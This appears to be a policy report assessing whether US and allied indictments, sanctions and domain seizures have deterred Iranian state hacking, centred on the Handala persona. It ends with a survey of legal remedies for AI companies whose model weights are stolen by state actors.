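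The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by Heidelberg University, includes only incidents with proof of a breach, so it leaves out many of the attacks that personas claim. The project's quarterly *Cyber Conflict Briefing* (Zettl-Schabath, Rottinger and colleagues, 2026) traced 13 incidents between April and June 2026 to Iran, more than half of them to the persona Handala. Iran topped the list of attacking countries for the first time. That does not prove that Iran was hacking more, because Russia's numbers may have dropped. EuRepoC recorded nothing that quarter from the Russian hacktivist group NoName057(16), after several international police operations.

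The true Iranian figure was probably higher than 13, because only about 56 per cent of the quarter's 162 incidents had a publicly identified culprit. If Iran was behind the same share of the other 71 or so as of those with an identified culprit, it carried out about ten more.

Microsoft's narrower count covers propaganda operations that involve hacking. The company attributed seven of these to Iran in 2021 and 24 in 2022, according to its report, which USIP reproduced.

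Israel's National Cyber Directorate counts much smaller events. Its head, Yossi Karadi, told a German newspaper that Israel registered about 1,600 hostile incidents in June 2025 and 4,800 in June 2026, according to The Citizen's *Iran cyberattacks on Israel surged in 2026*. Iran typically denies hacking other countries.

| Source | What it counts | Figures | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations | Known operations with a suspected state sponsor | 77 per cent since 2005 from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea together | Secret cases; victims outside the English-speaking world |
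| Zettl-Schabath and colleagues | Publicly reported incidents with a proven breach | 13 Iranian incidents worldwide, April to June 2026 | Incidents with no known culprit |
| Microsoft | Propaganda operations that involve hacking | 7 Iranian operations in 2021; 24 in 2022 | Ordinary spying; activity Microsoft cannot see |
| Israel's National Cyber Directorate | Hostile incidents in Israel | About 1,600 in June 2025; 4,800 in June 2026 | Attacks on other countries; how serious each incident was |

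These figures measure different things, so they can't be combined in a single graph. Counting rules can also change within one database. EuRepoC has recorded more attacks on critical infrastructure since early 2023 because it widened its inclusion rules, which partly explains its higher totals, according to Bund, Rottinger and Zettl-Schabath (2025) in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*.

Small counts also vary by chance. If Iran averaged 13 recorded incidents a quarter, the quarterly count would usually fall anywhere from 6 to 20 by chance alone. Charges that cut the average by 10 per cent would remove about one incident a quarter. Even if nothing else changed, researchers would need roughly 15 years of data before the charges and another 15 after them to tell that drop from chance.

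Large changes are easier to see, and several have happened around the time of the main legal measures.

| Period | Main legal measures | Reported change in Iranian hacking | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | None in public | Attacks on US banks weaken and stop | Banks improve their defences; Hassan Rouhani wins Iran's presidency |
| 2015–2017 | US charges, March 2016 | Fewer disruptive attacks on the US | Nuclear deal, July 2015 |
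| 2018 | US charges and sanctions, March | More phishing in May | US leaves the nuclear deal in May |
| 2021–2022 | US charges and sanctions, November 2021 | Propaganda operations rise from 7 to 24 | Protests in Iran from September 2022 |
| 2025 | US reward offers, June, August and December | Escalation against Israel from June | War between Israel and Iran in June |
| 2026 | EU sanctions, March; US charges and sanctions, August | More attacks on US critical infrastructure | War from 28 February |

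### Why did the bank attacks stop?

The attacks on American banks ended nearly three years before prosecutors charged anyone over them, so the charges cannot have stopped them.

A persona called the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters announced the campaign in September 2012. The hackers had taken over thousands of poorly secured websites and used them to flood the banks with traffic. The traffic peaked at nearly 140 gigabits per second, three times what the banks could handle, and their systems crashed. But the banks steadily improved their defences, and later rounds did less damage. Anderson and Sadjadpour found that a fourth round, in July 2013, had little visible effect.

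This looks like deterrence by denial, since the hackers had less reason to continue once the attacks stopped working. Diplomacy is another possible explanation. Rouhani, who had promised to improve relations with the West, won the presidency in June 2013, and Iran signed an interim nuclear agreement that November. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had concluded that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme, so progress in the talks would have weakened the motive.

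Improved defences fit the timing more closely, since the attacks were already weakening before the election. Iran also kept hacking American targets during the talks. From August 2013 its hackers spent months inside an unclassified US Navy network, and in 2014 they attacked the casino company Las Vegas Sands, whose owner had called for military force against Iran.

American intelligence agencies had apparently identified some of the bank hackers by April 2013. In principle, a private warning could have helped end the campaign, but there is no public evidence that anyone gave one.

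### The nuclear deal and its collapse

According to Anderson and Sadjadpour, the United States and Iran carried out fewer disruptive attacks on each other after the 2015 nuclear deal. The first charges against Iranian state hackers came eight months after the deal. The charges could have contributed to Iran's restraint, but the deal can explain both that restraint and the decline in reports of disruptive attacks on Iran, which the charges cannot explain.

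Iran kept hacking, but it chose different targets and methods. It concentrated on opponents at home and on rivals such as Israel and Saudi Arabia. Sabotage fell sharply in the United States but rose in Saudi Arabia, where hackers destroyed data in 2016 and 2017. Iranian spies also kept trying to get into Americans' personal email accounts. After the 2016 election, they targeted former Obama staff, Trump supporters and candidates for jobs in the new administration.

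President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. A day later, the security company CrowdStrike reported a "notable" increase in Iranian phishing, according to The Iran Primer's *The Invisible U.S.-Iran Cyber War*. Prosecutors had charged nine men from the Mabna Institute less than seven weeks earlier. If those charges discouraged other hackers, the political crisis quickly outweighed them. However, the report came from only one company, and the hackers may only have wanted to learn what other governments would do next.

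The Israeli research institute INSS (2024) described much of Iran's hacking as reactive. It said Iran built up its capabilities largely in response to Stuxnet and also used hacking to retaliate for the killing of General Qasem Soleimani. If that is right, the number of attacks depends heavily on what other countries do to Iran.

The increase in 2022 is harder to attribute to a single crisis. Microsoft detected 17 of that year's 24 propaganda operations from June onwards, so the rise began before protests broke out in Iran in September. Microsoft thought Emennet Pasargad ran most of Iran's propaganda operations, only months after the American charges and sanctions against it. Microsoft may have been looking harder by then, but that alone probably does not explain why the number of operations more than tripled.

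### Two wars

Israel's security service and cyber directorate said they had stopped hundreds of attempted attacks by Iranian intelligence in a year, and that attacks had escalated markedly since Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Israel National News reported. Israel's total for all hostile incidents tripled between June 2025 and June 2026. During that time the United States advertised new rewards for information on Iranian hackers and the EU sanctioned Emennet, but a second, larger war also began.

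Attacks on the United States rose more slowly. EuRepoC recorded 45 operations by all attackers against American targets in the first three months of 2026. Its *Cyber Conflict Briefing* (2026) for that quarter found no measurable change from the long-term average, but the war had only started on 28 February, and some attacks take more than a month to come to light. In March the World Economic Forum (2026) quoted the medical device company Stryker as saying it had no indication of malware after a breach, but by July Zettl-Schabath and colleagues were citing the same breach as an example of data-wiping malware paralysing a victim's network.

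War may also have made hacking harder for Iran. The security company NCC Group judged in March that Iran's capabilities were "degraded but remain operational", ASIS International reported. Iran had cut off most of its own internet access to control information, but its hackers kept working by using networks they had broken into earlier, servers abroad and front companies. Most of their attacks attracted attention but did little damage.

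Between April and June, recorded operations against the United States rose to 51, although the worldwide total fell. Zettl-Schabath and colleagues linked an increase in attacks on American critical infrastructure to the conflict. The wave of attacks on water systems followed in July, and some of the preparation had probably begun before the war. The quiet first month is therefore weak evidence of restraint, because the hackers may have needed time to prepare.

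### Deterrence or adaptation?

A deterred hacker gives up an attack he would otherwise have made, while one who adapts still carries it out but makes it harder to trace.

When the first Mabna charges came out in 2018, Rhea Siers, a former NSA official, told The Cipher Brief that the IRGC would not stop hacking out of fear of indictments but might take more care to hide its use of outside groups.

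Iran's use of personas and contractors did not begin as a response to American charges, and both practices are useful even without the threat of prosecution. Hackers affiliated with the IRGC were already calling themselves the Iranian Cyber Army in 2009, when they attacked opposition websites after a disputed election, according to *The Iranian Cyber Threat* (Freilich, 2024). Two private companies allegedly carried out the bank attacks.

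EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* notes that Russia and China also increasingly rely on outside groups. Their hackers face American charges too, so exposure could have encouraged the practice in all three countries. But the three governments may simply find outside groups cheap and convenient.

Changes that come right after exposure are better evidence of adaptation. Anderson and Sadjadpour found that Iranian hackers often abandoned malware as soon as researchers publicly described it, and that identifiable hackers moved between groups. Emennet likewise changed its name after the 2019 sanctions. More recently, researchers have linked MuddyWater, which the United States publicly tied to the MOIS in 2022, to attacks using the Chaos ransomware. A victim could easily mistake such an attack for ordinary crime.

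Rocket Kitten was the most active Iranian hacking group from 2014 to 2016 and then faded away. In 2015 researchers identified one of its malware developers as Yaser Balaghi from the pseudonym he left in the code. Nine years later American prosecutors charged a man of the same name with hacking Trump's presidential campaign. If he is the same person, he kept working after the group disappeared.

Adapting to exposure still takes effort. Anderson and Sadjadpour thought Iranian teams had no more than ten members. If one member spends a year setting up new companies and servers, the team loses at least a tenth of its labour for that year. Exposure could therefore slightly reduce the number of attacks without frightening anyone.

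### The missing comparison

To measure the effect of the indictments, sanctions and rewards, researchers would have to know how much Iran would have hacked without them, which nobody can observe. *Cyber Deterrence is Overrated*, a paper from the German research institute SWP, argues that it is logically impossible to prove why an attack did not happen.

A war could hide a real effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that Iran normally carries out 20 attacks a quarter and charges prevent 15 per cent of them.

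| Situation | Attacks without charges | Attacks with charges |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quarter | 20 | 17 |
| War triples attacks | 60 | 51 |
| Nuclear deal halves attacks | 10 | 8.5 |

If a war begins soon after the charges, the charges prevent nine attacks a quarter, but the public sees attacks rise from 20 to 51 and concludes that the charges failed. If a nuclear deal follows instead, attacks fall by more than half, mostly because of the deal, but officials may credit the charges.

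Researchers cannot recover the effect from the totals alone, because they have one equation with two unknowns:

observed attacks = normal attacks × effect of war × (1 − share deterred)

The figure of 51 would result if the war tripled attacks and the charges deterred 15 per cent of them. It would also result if the war multiplied attacks by 2.55 and the charges deterred none, or if the war multiplied them by 3.4 and the charges deterred a quarter.

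One solution is to compare Iran with other countries. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) reports that recorded operations against EU targets fell from 211 in 2024 to 179 in 2025, and those against the rest of the world fell from 583 to 480. A 15 per cent drop in Iranian operations that year would therefore only have followed the general trend. The comparison is imperfect because no other country had Iran's combination of wars, sanctions and nuclear talks.

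Researchers could also compare Iranian units that the United States has charged with units it has not. Both would face the same war, but the comparison could exaggerate the effect of charges because Iran can move work between units. Suppose two units each carry out 30 attacks a year, and after prosecutors charge members of one, Iran transfers ten attacks to the other. The charged unit would then carry out 20 and the other 40, so the charges would appear to have worked very well even though the total was still 60.

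The same uncertainty extends beyond Iran. In *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*, a study for the British think tank RUSI, Hurel and Mott (2025) considered it unclear whether Western deterrence efforts had meaningfully reduced the frequency, scale or severity of attacks on critical infrastructure.

### Is Iran holding back?

Iran has sometimes done less damage than it threatened. In June 2026 Handala stole customer data from the Californian water company Cal Water and said it could also interrupt the water supply but had decided not to for now. Anderson and Sadjadpour thought Iran deliberately limited its earlier disruptive attacks, usually to answering cyberattacks in kind. A government that feared further punishment might behave this way.

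But experts found no sign that Handala had reached Cal Water's control systems, so it may have been bluffing. Even if Iran is holding back, it has more to fear from American bombs than from indictments. The best argument for legal measures is that they help a little, by forcing small teams to spend time on secrecy and perhaps putting off some recruits. A war could easily hide a 10 or 15 per cent reduction in hacking.

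The main evidence against any effect comes from the periods between major crises. Emennet's propaganda operations increased after the charges and sanctions of November 2021, when Iran was not at war with the United States. Iran's hackers also seem to have become more skilful. Anderson and Sadjadpour saw little improvement in the decade before 2018, but in February 2022 American intelligence agencies described Iran's "growing expertise", according to the Washington think tank FDD (2022). By then the United States had been charging Iranian state hackers for almost six years.

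On this evidence, legal measures have probably had little effect on how much Iran hacks. A small reduction remains possible.

Pay records could help show whether naming a contractor puts off potential recruits. If it does, the contractor should have to pay more than similar firms or accept weaker applicants. If its pay and staff turnover stay the same, recruits probably don't care. Leaked documents have already revealed who owns some contractors, so pay records could leak too.

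Internal Iranian messages would be even more useful. Messages that showed commanders cancelling operations, or hackers refusing assignments, because they feared charges would be evidence of deterrence, while messages that discussed only new company names and servers would suggest adaptation. Western agencies may already have intercepted such messages and kept them secret.

Researchers could also learn more by counting the attacks that each identifiable Iranian unit attempts, using the same rules every year. Counts of successful attacks fall when victims improve their defences, as the banks did in 2013, even if the hackers are trying just as hard.

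## What else do these measures achieve, and what do they cost?

Legal measures can be useful even if they deter nobody. A court can take a propaganda site offline, and the evidence that investigators publish can help companies protect themselves. But cases take up prosecutors' time and can give hackers the publicity they want. The seizure of Handala's websites in March 2026 is the best Iranian example, because the evidence, the hackers' response and a leak of the FBI director's emails all became public within nine days.

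### Seizing a website

A domain name is the address people type to reach a website. The website may be on a server anywhere in the world, but many of the companies that register domain names are American, and American courts can give them orders. To seize a domain, an FBI agent swears an affidavit explaining why someone has probably used the domain to commit a crime. If a judge agrees, the company must point the address to an FBI server, where visitors see a seizure notice. The owner cannot object beforehand.

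Both domains with Handala's name ended in .to, the country code of Tonga. US authorities could still reach them because a California company, Tonic, registers .to addresses. In an earlier case against Nulled, a forum for cybercriminals, a court ordered Tonic to redirect the forum's address to the FBI and block any transfer, according to court papers in Flashpoint's *Seizure Warrant Nulled*. Prosecutors probably used the same method against Handala.

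The Justice Department did not name the law behind the March seizure in its announcement. In an unrelated domain seizure, the Justice Department (2024) cited the computer fraud law, which lets the government take property used to violate it. To seize a set of domains in 2020, it relied on sanctions law and on the law that requires agents of foreign governments to register. Prosecutors need only probable cause to get a seizure warrant, and they do not have to know who the hackers are.

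The federal court in Maryland issued the warrant on 19 March, according to Cybersecurity Dive, eight days after Handala claimed the attack on the medical device company Stryker. The FBI said it had connected the four domains through shared leak sites, Iranian internet addresses and a common routine of hacking victims and then publishing their data under a false activist name. Prosecutors also described harm to patient care. Some Maryland hospitals cut their connections to Stryker as a precaution, and clinicians had to consult each other by radio, according to The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence*. The department did not name any of the hackers.

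Handala's site was back a day later because the FBI had seized only its web address. The hackers still had the stolen files and could attach them to a new domain in minutes or hours, Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Cybersecurity Dive. He told Reuters that Handala had lost dozens of Telegram channels, social media accounts and domains without slowing down much, CP24 reported. If prosecutors needed eight days to seize each new domain and the hackers needed one day to replace it, the site would still be online about 89 per cent of the time.

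Michael Vatis, who founded the FBI's former centre for protecting infrastructure, told Cybersecurity Dive that the seizure did nothing to stop Handala's attacks. Later events support him. Recorded Future (2026) has since linked the persona to physical threats as well as hacking. CNA's *Iran-linked hackers steal US inmate data, send bomb threats to jails* (2026) reports that Handala told Reuters in November that it had sent bomb threats to prisons across the United States.

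The Record reported that Israeli officials also claimed, in the week of the seizure, that airstrikes had killed several of Handala's Iranian leaders. If this was true, the persona survived a much heavier loss than the seizure of four domains.

### What defenders learn

The FBI published a technical alert about the MOIS's malware on 20 March, the day after the seizure. It wanted to warn people about the threat and tell them how to reduce the risk, according to HSToday's *Iranian Cyber Actors Using Telegram for Malware Delivery, FBI FLASH Warns*. The hackers disguised the first part of the malware as a common Windows program. Infosecurity Magazine's *Handala Group Tied to Iranian Hack‑and‑Leak Operations, FBI Reveals* explained that the second part connected the victim's computer to automated Telegram accounts, which the hackers used to control it and copy files. A company whose staff do not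 use Telegram could therefore look for infections by checking whether any of its computers contact Telegram.

According to Security Boulevard's *FBI Seizes Two Websites Linked to Pro-Iranian Group Handala* (2026), the hackers who attacked Stryker took over an administrator's account and used Microsoft Intune, a tool for managing company devices remotely, to reset devices to their factory settings. Cybersecurity Dive put the number of wiped devices in the thousands, and The Record put it at more than 200,000. Within about a week of the attack, Microsoft and American agencies had published advice on securing Intune.

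Companies could follow that advice without knowing who had attacked Stryker. Much of the value to defenders therefore comes from the technical alerts, which agencies could publish without charging or naming anyone. Hinck and Maurer also thought that details such as the attackers' internet addresses were better suited to an alert than an indictment, though they suggested that charges might persuade more companies to act on such details.

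Knowing who the hackers are helps a company judge how serious a threat is. More than 60 pro-Iranian groups mobilised within hours of the first American and Israeli strikes in February 2026, according to the security company CloudSEK, cited by Security Boulevard. Most companies cannot tell which of these groups are amateurs and which have an intelligence ministry behind them. The FBI made this clear for Handala by linking it to the MOIS and to Homeland Justice, the persona behind the attacks on Albania, as Hackread's *FBI Warns of Iran’s Handala Hack Group Using Fake Apps* reported.

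DomainTools Investigations' *MOIS Linked MOIST GRASSHOPPER / Homeland Justice / KarmaBelow80 / Handala Hackers* built on this link, tracing the same operation from Albania in 2022, through a persona called Karma that attacked Israeli organisations in late 2023, to Handala from 2024 onwards. The hackers had been inside Albania's networks for more than a year before anyone noticed, so a company threatened by Handala should check for old break-ins as well as new ones.

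The correction has only partly reached the public. A week after the Justice Department's announcement, the Associated Press still called Handala a "pro-Iranian, pro-Palestinian hacking group", although it added that such groups carry out attacks on Iran's behalf (Tucker (2026), in *Pro-Iranian hackers claim they breached FBI Director Kash Patel’s personal email*).

Official accusations also help security researchers and victims. Maurer and Hinck (2019), in *What’s the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?*, argued that charges make researchers more credible by confirming their findings. A year later, they pointed out that blaming a foreign state can help a company avoid hard questions about its own security. They wrote that prosecutors had brought the 2016 bank case largely because big banks wanted a public response.

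### A basis for sanctions and allied action

Charges can lead to other measures, such as sanctions. Maurer and Hinck note that the Treasury later sanctioned the Iranians named in the bank case. It did so in September 2017, about 18 months after the charges. In August 2026 the Treasury took only six days to sanction four of the men in the new Mabna indictment. But it could probably have sanctioned them without charges, as it has other Iranian hackers.

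A measure that follows an indictment can do much more when the accused depends on American suppliers. In 2018 the United States charged Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker, over the theft of chip designs. In the same week, the Commerce Department banned exports of American chip components to the company, which cut off its supplies. Iranian contractors have no comparable trade with the United States.

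Charges can also help allies coordinate. In October 2018 American prosecutors unsealed charges against seven Russian military intelligence officers as Britain, the Netherlands and Canada blamed Russia for the same hacking. In their 2020 study, Hinck and Maurer found no ally that had publicly brought its own charges alleging that a state was responsible for hacking. The French investigation of Shahid Kaveh suggests that allies are becoming more willing to do so.

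### Secrets and prosecutors' time

An accusation can show hackers how investigators identified them. In the Handala case, the FBI revealed that it had found Iranian internet addresses and an Outlook email account that the hackers had used to send death threats. The hackers could now hide their location more carefully and avoid American email providers. The FBI blacked out parts of the affidavit and presumably decided that the clues it left in were worth revealing.

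Prosecutors can delay publishing charges until a source is no longer useful. But Maurer and Hinck warn that by then the hackers may have changed their methods or stopped working for the government, so the charges would have less effect. They also worry that charges over attacks on critical infrastructure could show other hackers how to carry out similar attacks, especially if nobody is arrested.

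The Justice Department does not publish what its Iranian cases cost, so outsiders cannot compare the expense with the results. The main drawback may be that these cases take investigators away from others. An FBI agent who spends a year identifying men in Tehran cannot spend that year pursuing ransomware criminals who travel and can be arrested, as Sina Gholinejad was at an American airport.

Seizing a domain is much quicker than building a criminal case, though investigators had presumably collected evidence on the older of the four domains for years.

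### Publicity and credibility

Unlike most criminals, a hacker persona such as Handala needs attention, and the seizure gave it material to make itself look dangerous. Handala said the seizure would "only confirm the impact of our mission", Security Boulevard reported. In another message, quoted by The National (2026), the group listed the seizure alongside threats of assassination and bombing as attempts to silence it.

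The extra publicity is hard to measure because the attack on Stryker had already made Handala famous. Iranian state media also promote the group. PressTV's *Handala hacker group publishes selfie images of 700 Israeli ‘security’ personnel* (2026) publicised Handala's claim to have taken pictures through the phone cameras of hundreds of Israelis.

Other hackers seem to value Handala's name. *MrHex* (DomainTools Investigations, 2026) describes a newer Iran-linked group that calls Handala its "brothers" and says Handala gave it data on Israeli and American targets. Handala would probably have attracted such partners without the Justice Department's attention.

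Officials can make the problem worse by promising too much. Attorney General Pamela Bondi announced the seizure of the Iranian sites by saying they would "no longer broadcast anti-American hate", but Handala was broadcasting again the next day. Maurer and Hinck had warned the Justice Department in 2019 not to overstate what charges achieve. They also thought each new set of charges puts less pressure on a government that has come to expect them.

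Prosecutors cannot easily solve this by bringing fewer cases, because that could revive the worry about impunity.

### How has Iran responded?

On 27 March Handala published photographs, a résumé and emails from FBI Director Kash Patel's personal account. The group said it was responding to the seizure and to the $10 million reward for information about its members, according to CyberScoop's *Iranian hackers, Handala, claim to compromise FBI Director Kash Patel’s personal data*. Handala also claimed to have classified files. The FBI confirmed that hackers had targeted Patel's email but said the material was old and contained no government information.

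The hackers may have stolen the emails long before the seizure. Tucker cited news reports from December 2024 that the FBI had told Patel he had been targeted by Iranian hackers. Many of the documents were more than ten years old. Handala may have chosen to release the emails after the seizure, or it may have planned to publish them anyway.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | News reports say Iranian hackers targeted Patel |
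| 1 March 2026 | Handala emails death threats to two critics of Iran and offers $250,000 for killing them |
| 6–9 March | Handala publishes the personal details of about 190 people it links to Israel's army or government |
| 11 March | Handala claims the attack on Stryker |
| Mid-March | The United States offers a reward for information about Handala |
| 19 March | The FBI seizes the four domains |
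| 20 March | Handala's site returns; the FBI publishes its malware alert |
| 27 March | Handala publishes Patel's emails; the United States repeats its reward offer |

Handala was already publishing personal data and offering money for killings before the United States took these measures, so the seizure did not cause the group to start leaking, though it may have influenced whom it targeted in late March. Handala has also continued without an obvious legal trigger. On 6 December, the day the Israeli politician Gadi Eisenkot's mandate to form a government was due to expire, it threatened his daughter and published family documents, according to Inquisitr's *Iran-linked hackers threaten Gadi Eisenkot's daughter, leak family photos* (2026).

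The State Department repeated its reward offer within hours of the FBI's confirmation and also asked for information about an Iranian technology company, Parsian Afzar Rayan Borna (SC Media's *US bounty on Iranian hackers reissued*). Handala announced its own $50 million bounty for killing President Trump and Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. It called the bounty retaliation (IBTimes UK's *Cyber Group Behind Kash Patel Email Hack Issues $50M 'Bounty' Threat*), and Kerala Kaumudi reported that it was a response to the American reward. An Iranian parliamentary committee later prepared a bill offering €50 million for the same killings, but as revenge for Ali Khamenei's death. The war gave Iran a far stronger motive for such threats than a reward offer did.

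Iran could also bring charges. In June 2020 Tehran's prosecutor announced arrest warrants for Trump and more than 30 other people over the killing of General Qasem Soleimani. He asked Interpol for help, but Interpol refused. The case was unrelated to hacking, but it shows that Iran is willing to accuse American officials of crimes. There is no well-known case of Iran charging an American prosecutor or military hacker in response to an indictment.

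Other countries have retaliated more directly. Russia blacklisted US Justice Department officials over the arrest of Roman Seleznev, a Russian hacker, in the Maldives. China detained the Canadian Michael Kovrig after Canada arrested a Huawei executive at America's request. Both governments were responding to an arrest, which is rare in the Iranian cases. If police in Europe arrested an IRGC officer, Westerners in Iran would probably be most at risk. Iran has exchanged foreign prisoners for its own citizens before.

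### Which benefits are documented?

The public can check that the FBI took four domains offline, that agencies published technical advice and that sanctions followed some charges. It is harder to tell whether the advice prevented attacks. American agencies warned utilities about exposed controllers in April 2026, and hackers still targeted more than 100 water systems that July. Some utilities may have avoided attack by following the warning, but nobody has published a count.

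Claims about what happens inside Iran have even less support. Maurer and Hinck thought one of the policy's more promising uses was to drive contractors and the state apart, but they acknowledged that nobody had followed up in detail on many of the accused who remained abroad.

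## What can the law do for an AI company attacked by a state?

An AI company attacked by state hackers can ask the FBI to investigate, press for charges or sanctions, and sue. These measures work best against a thief who lives or does business in the United States and are weakest against an intelligence officer in Iran. None of them can reliably recover a stolen copy of an AI model.

### Reporting the attack and keeping the evidence

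The victim usually holds the best evidence and can easily destroy it by accident. If engineers wipe a hacked server and rebuild it from a backup, they may restore the service within hours but erase the record of what the intruder copied. A company that wants the option of going to court should copy the affected disks and save its access logs before rebuilding anything. It should also record who has handled the copies and logs, because a defence lawyer may later ask whether somebody altered them. It can report the attack to an FBI field office or through the bureau's online complaint centre.

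Investigators have powers that the company lacks. With a court's permission, they can search a suspect's home and demand records from email providers, and they can ask foreign police for help. If the company broke into the thief's server to delete the stolen files, it would probably be committing a computer crime.

Reporting an attack also has drawbacks. A trial can expose embarrassing security failures, and investigators may ask a company to stay quiet while they watch the intruder. But a company listed on an American stock exchange must tell investors about a serious attack within four business days of deciding that the attack matters to them, unless the attorney general agrees to a delay on safety or security grounds.

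### Theft or espionage?

Prosecutors can charge a hacker with computer intrusion no matter what he copies. If he takes trade secrets, they can also charge him under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which applies to employees as well as outsiders. The act defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, should qualify if the company keeps them secret. Weights that anyone can download do not qualify, and a company that let hundreds of employees copy its weights freely might struggle to show that it had protected them.

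The act contains two main crimes. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) gives the maximum penalties.

| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the thief means to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine per count | $250,000 | $5 million |

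The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows how much harder economic espionage is to prove than trade secret theft. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, between about May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded to his personal cloud account more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software Google uses to train and run large AI models. During that time he discussed a senior job at one Chinese technology company and began setting up another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and he later applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

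In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. His ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), said there was no sign at the trial that Ding's colleagues in China were connected to the government. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that prosecutors usually prove this kind of intent through messages, payments or a documented relationship. Prosecutors could face the same difficulty with an Iranian contractor that sells to private customers as well as the state, unless they could show that the hackers knew a particular file was going to the state.

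Chhabria sentenced Ding in September to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Another engineer, Chenguang Gong, received 46 months after pleading guilty to one count. The U.S. Department of Justice said he had transferred more than 3,600 files from an employer that developed missile-detection technology for the American government. Sentences this far apart make it hard for an employee tempted to steal to predict his punishment.

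### Sanctions for stealing secrets

Lawsuits, prosecutions and a company's own security often fall short when the thief is abroad, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's guide, *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. A newer option is sanctions under the U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023). At least once a year, the president must give congressional committees a list of foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must pose a significant threat to the country's security, foreign policy or economy.

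Besides the thief, the law covers anyone who gave the theft significant support, companies the thief controls, and the chief executives and directors of companies involved. Its definition of "knowingly" includes people who should have known. The president could therefore sanction a foreign company for running stolen weights even if someone else stole them.

The president must freeze a listed individual's American property and bar him from the United States. For a listed company, he must impose at least five of twelve penalties, such as freezing its property, restricting exports to it, or banning Americans from investing in it. He can waive the sanctions if he decides this is in the national interest. The law expires in January 2030.

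The State Department first used the act on 24 February 2026, more than three years after it became law. King & Spalding's *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the department sanctioned Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian whose company Operation Zero buys and sells ways to break into software, and two of his companies. The Treasury put all three on its main sanctions list the same day. The act seems to have added little in that case, since the Treasury could already freeze their property.

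In October the department used the act against five Chinese organisations connected to Ding. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reported that they included his start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm that had given the start-up seed money in return for a stake. The other three are MiraclePlus funds or companies that those funds own. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five organisations' shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that China's government strongly objected.

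The penalty on MiraclePlus may matter more than the one on the start-up. An investor that backs many companies and may want American partners has a reason to ask future founders where their technology came from. But the sanctions came almost three years after Ding moved the files to his own computer.

The older order on cyberattacks can also apply to people who use stolen secrets. When the Treasury sanctioned Arman Kahzadian in August 2026, it accused him of receiving or using business information that hackers had stolen, Starks reported. A victim cannot impose any of these sanctions and can only give evidence to officials, who may not act on it.

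### Taking over the attackers' websites

A company can sue hackers without waiting for prosecutors. Microsoft did so in 2019 against an Iranian group it calls Phosphorus, also known as APT35 or Charming Kitten. The hackers posed as friends on social media or sent false security warnings. Their links led to malware or to forms that collected passwords. The websites' names often combined a familiar brand with a word such as "verify".

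Microsoft had been tracking the group since 2013, according to its *New steps to protect customers from hacking*. Before suing, it asked the companies that list domain names to help with the website transfer. It then sued in the federal court in Washington, D.C. The case was sealed at first, so the hackers had no warning. Microsoft did not need their real names, because American courts allow suits against unnamed defendants. It argued that they had broken computer-crime law and misused its trademarks, and the judge ordered the transfer of 99 websites.

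Microsoft sent the traffic from those sites to its own server, called a sinkhole, so infected computers that tried to contact the hackers reached Microsoft instead. The hackers lost contact with their victims through those sites, and Microsoft used what it learned to improve its security products.

Phosphorus was soon active again. In October 2019 Microsoft reported that the group had attacked 241 email accounts over 30 days in August and September and got into four. Some of the 241 were connected to an American presidential campaign. Microsoft had already gone to court 15 times against Strontium, a Russian group, and taken control of 91 websites, about six each time. Domains are cheap to replace, and Handala also replaced its sites after the FBI seized them.

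An AI company could use the same method against websites that imitate its login page to steal employees' passwords. The lawsuit could prevent a theft if the company acted before anyone used a stolen password to copy the weights, but afterwards it would mainly help the company find other victims.

### Suing the thief or the state

Since 2016, companies have been able to sue over stolen trade secrets in federal court, even when most of the theft happened abroad, as long as part of it happened in the United States. A judge can award damages and forbid the thief to use the secret. Such a ruling is a serious threat to a foreign company with American customers or property, but a hacker in Iran can ignore it.

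A lawsuit against Iran itself would probably fail. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, American courts cannot hear a case against a foreign state unless an exception applies. One exception covers commercial activity, but judges have treated spying as a government activity, even when the target is a businessman. Another covers property damage and similar wrongs in the United States, but several courts have required the whole wrong to happen there.

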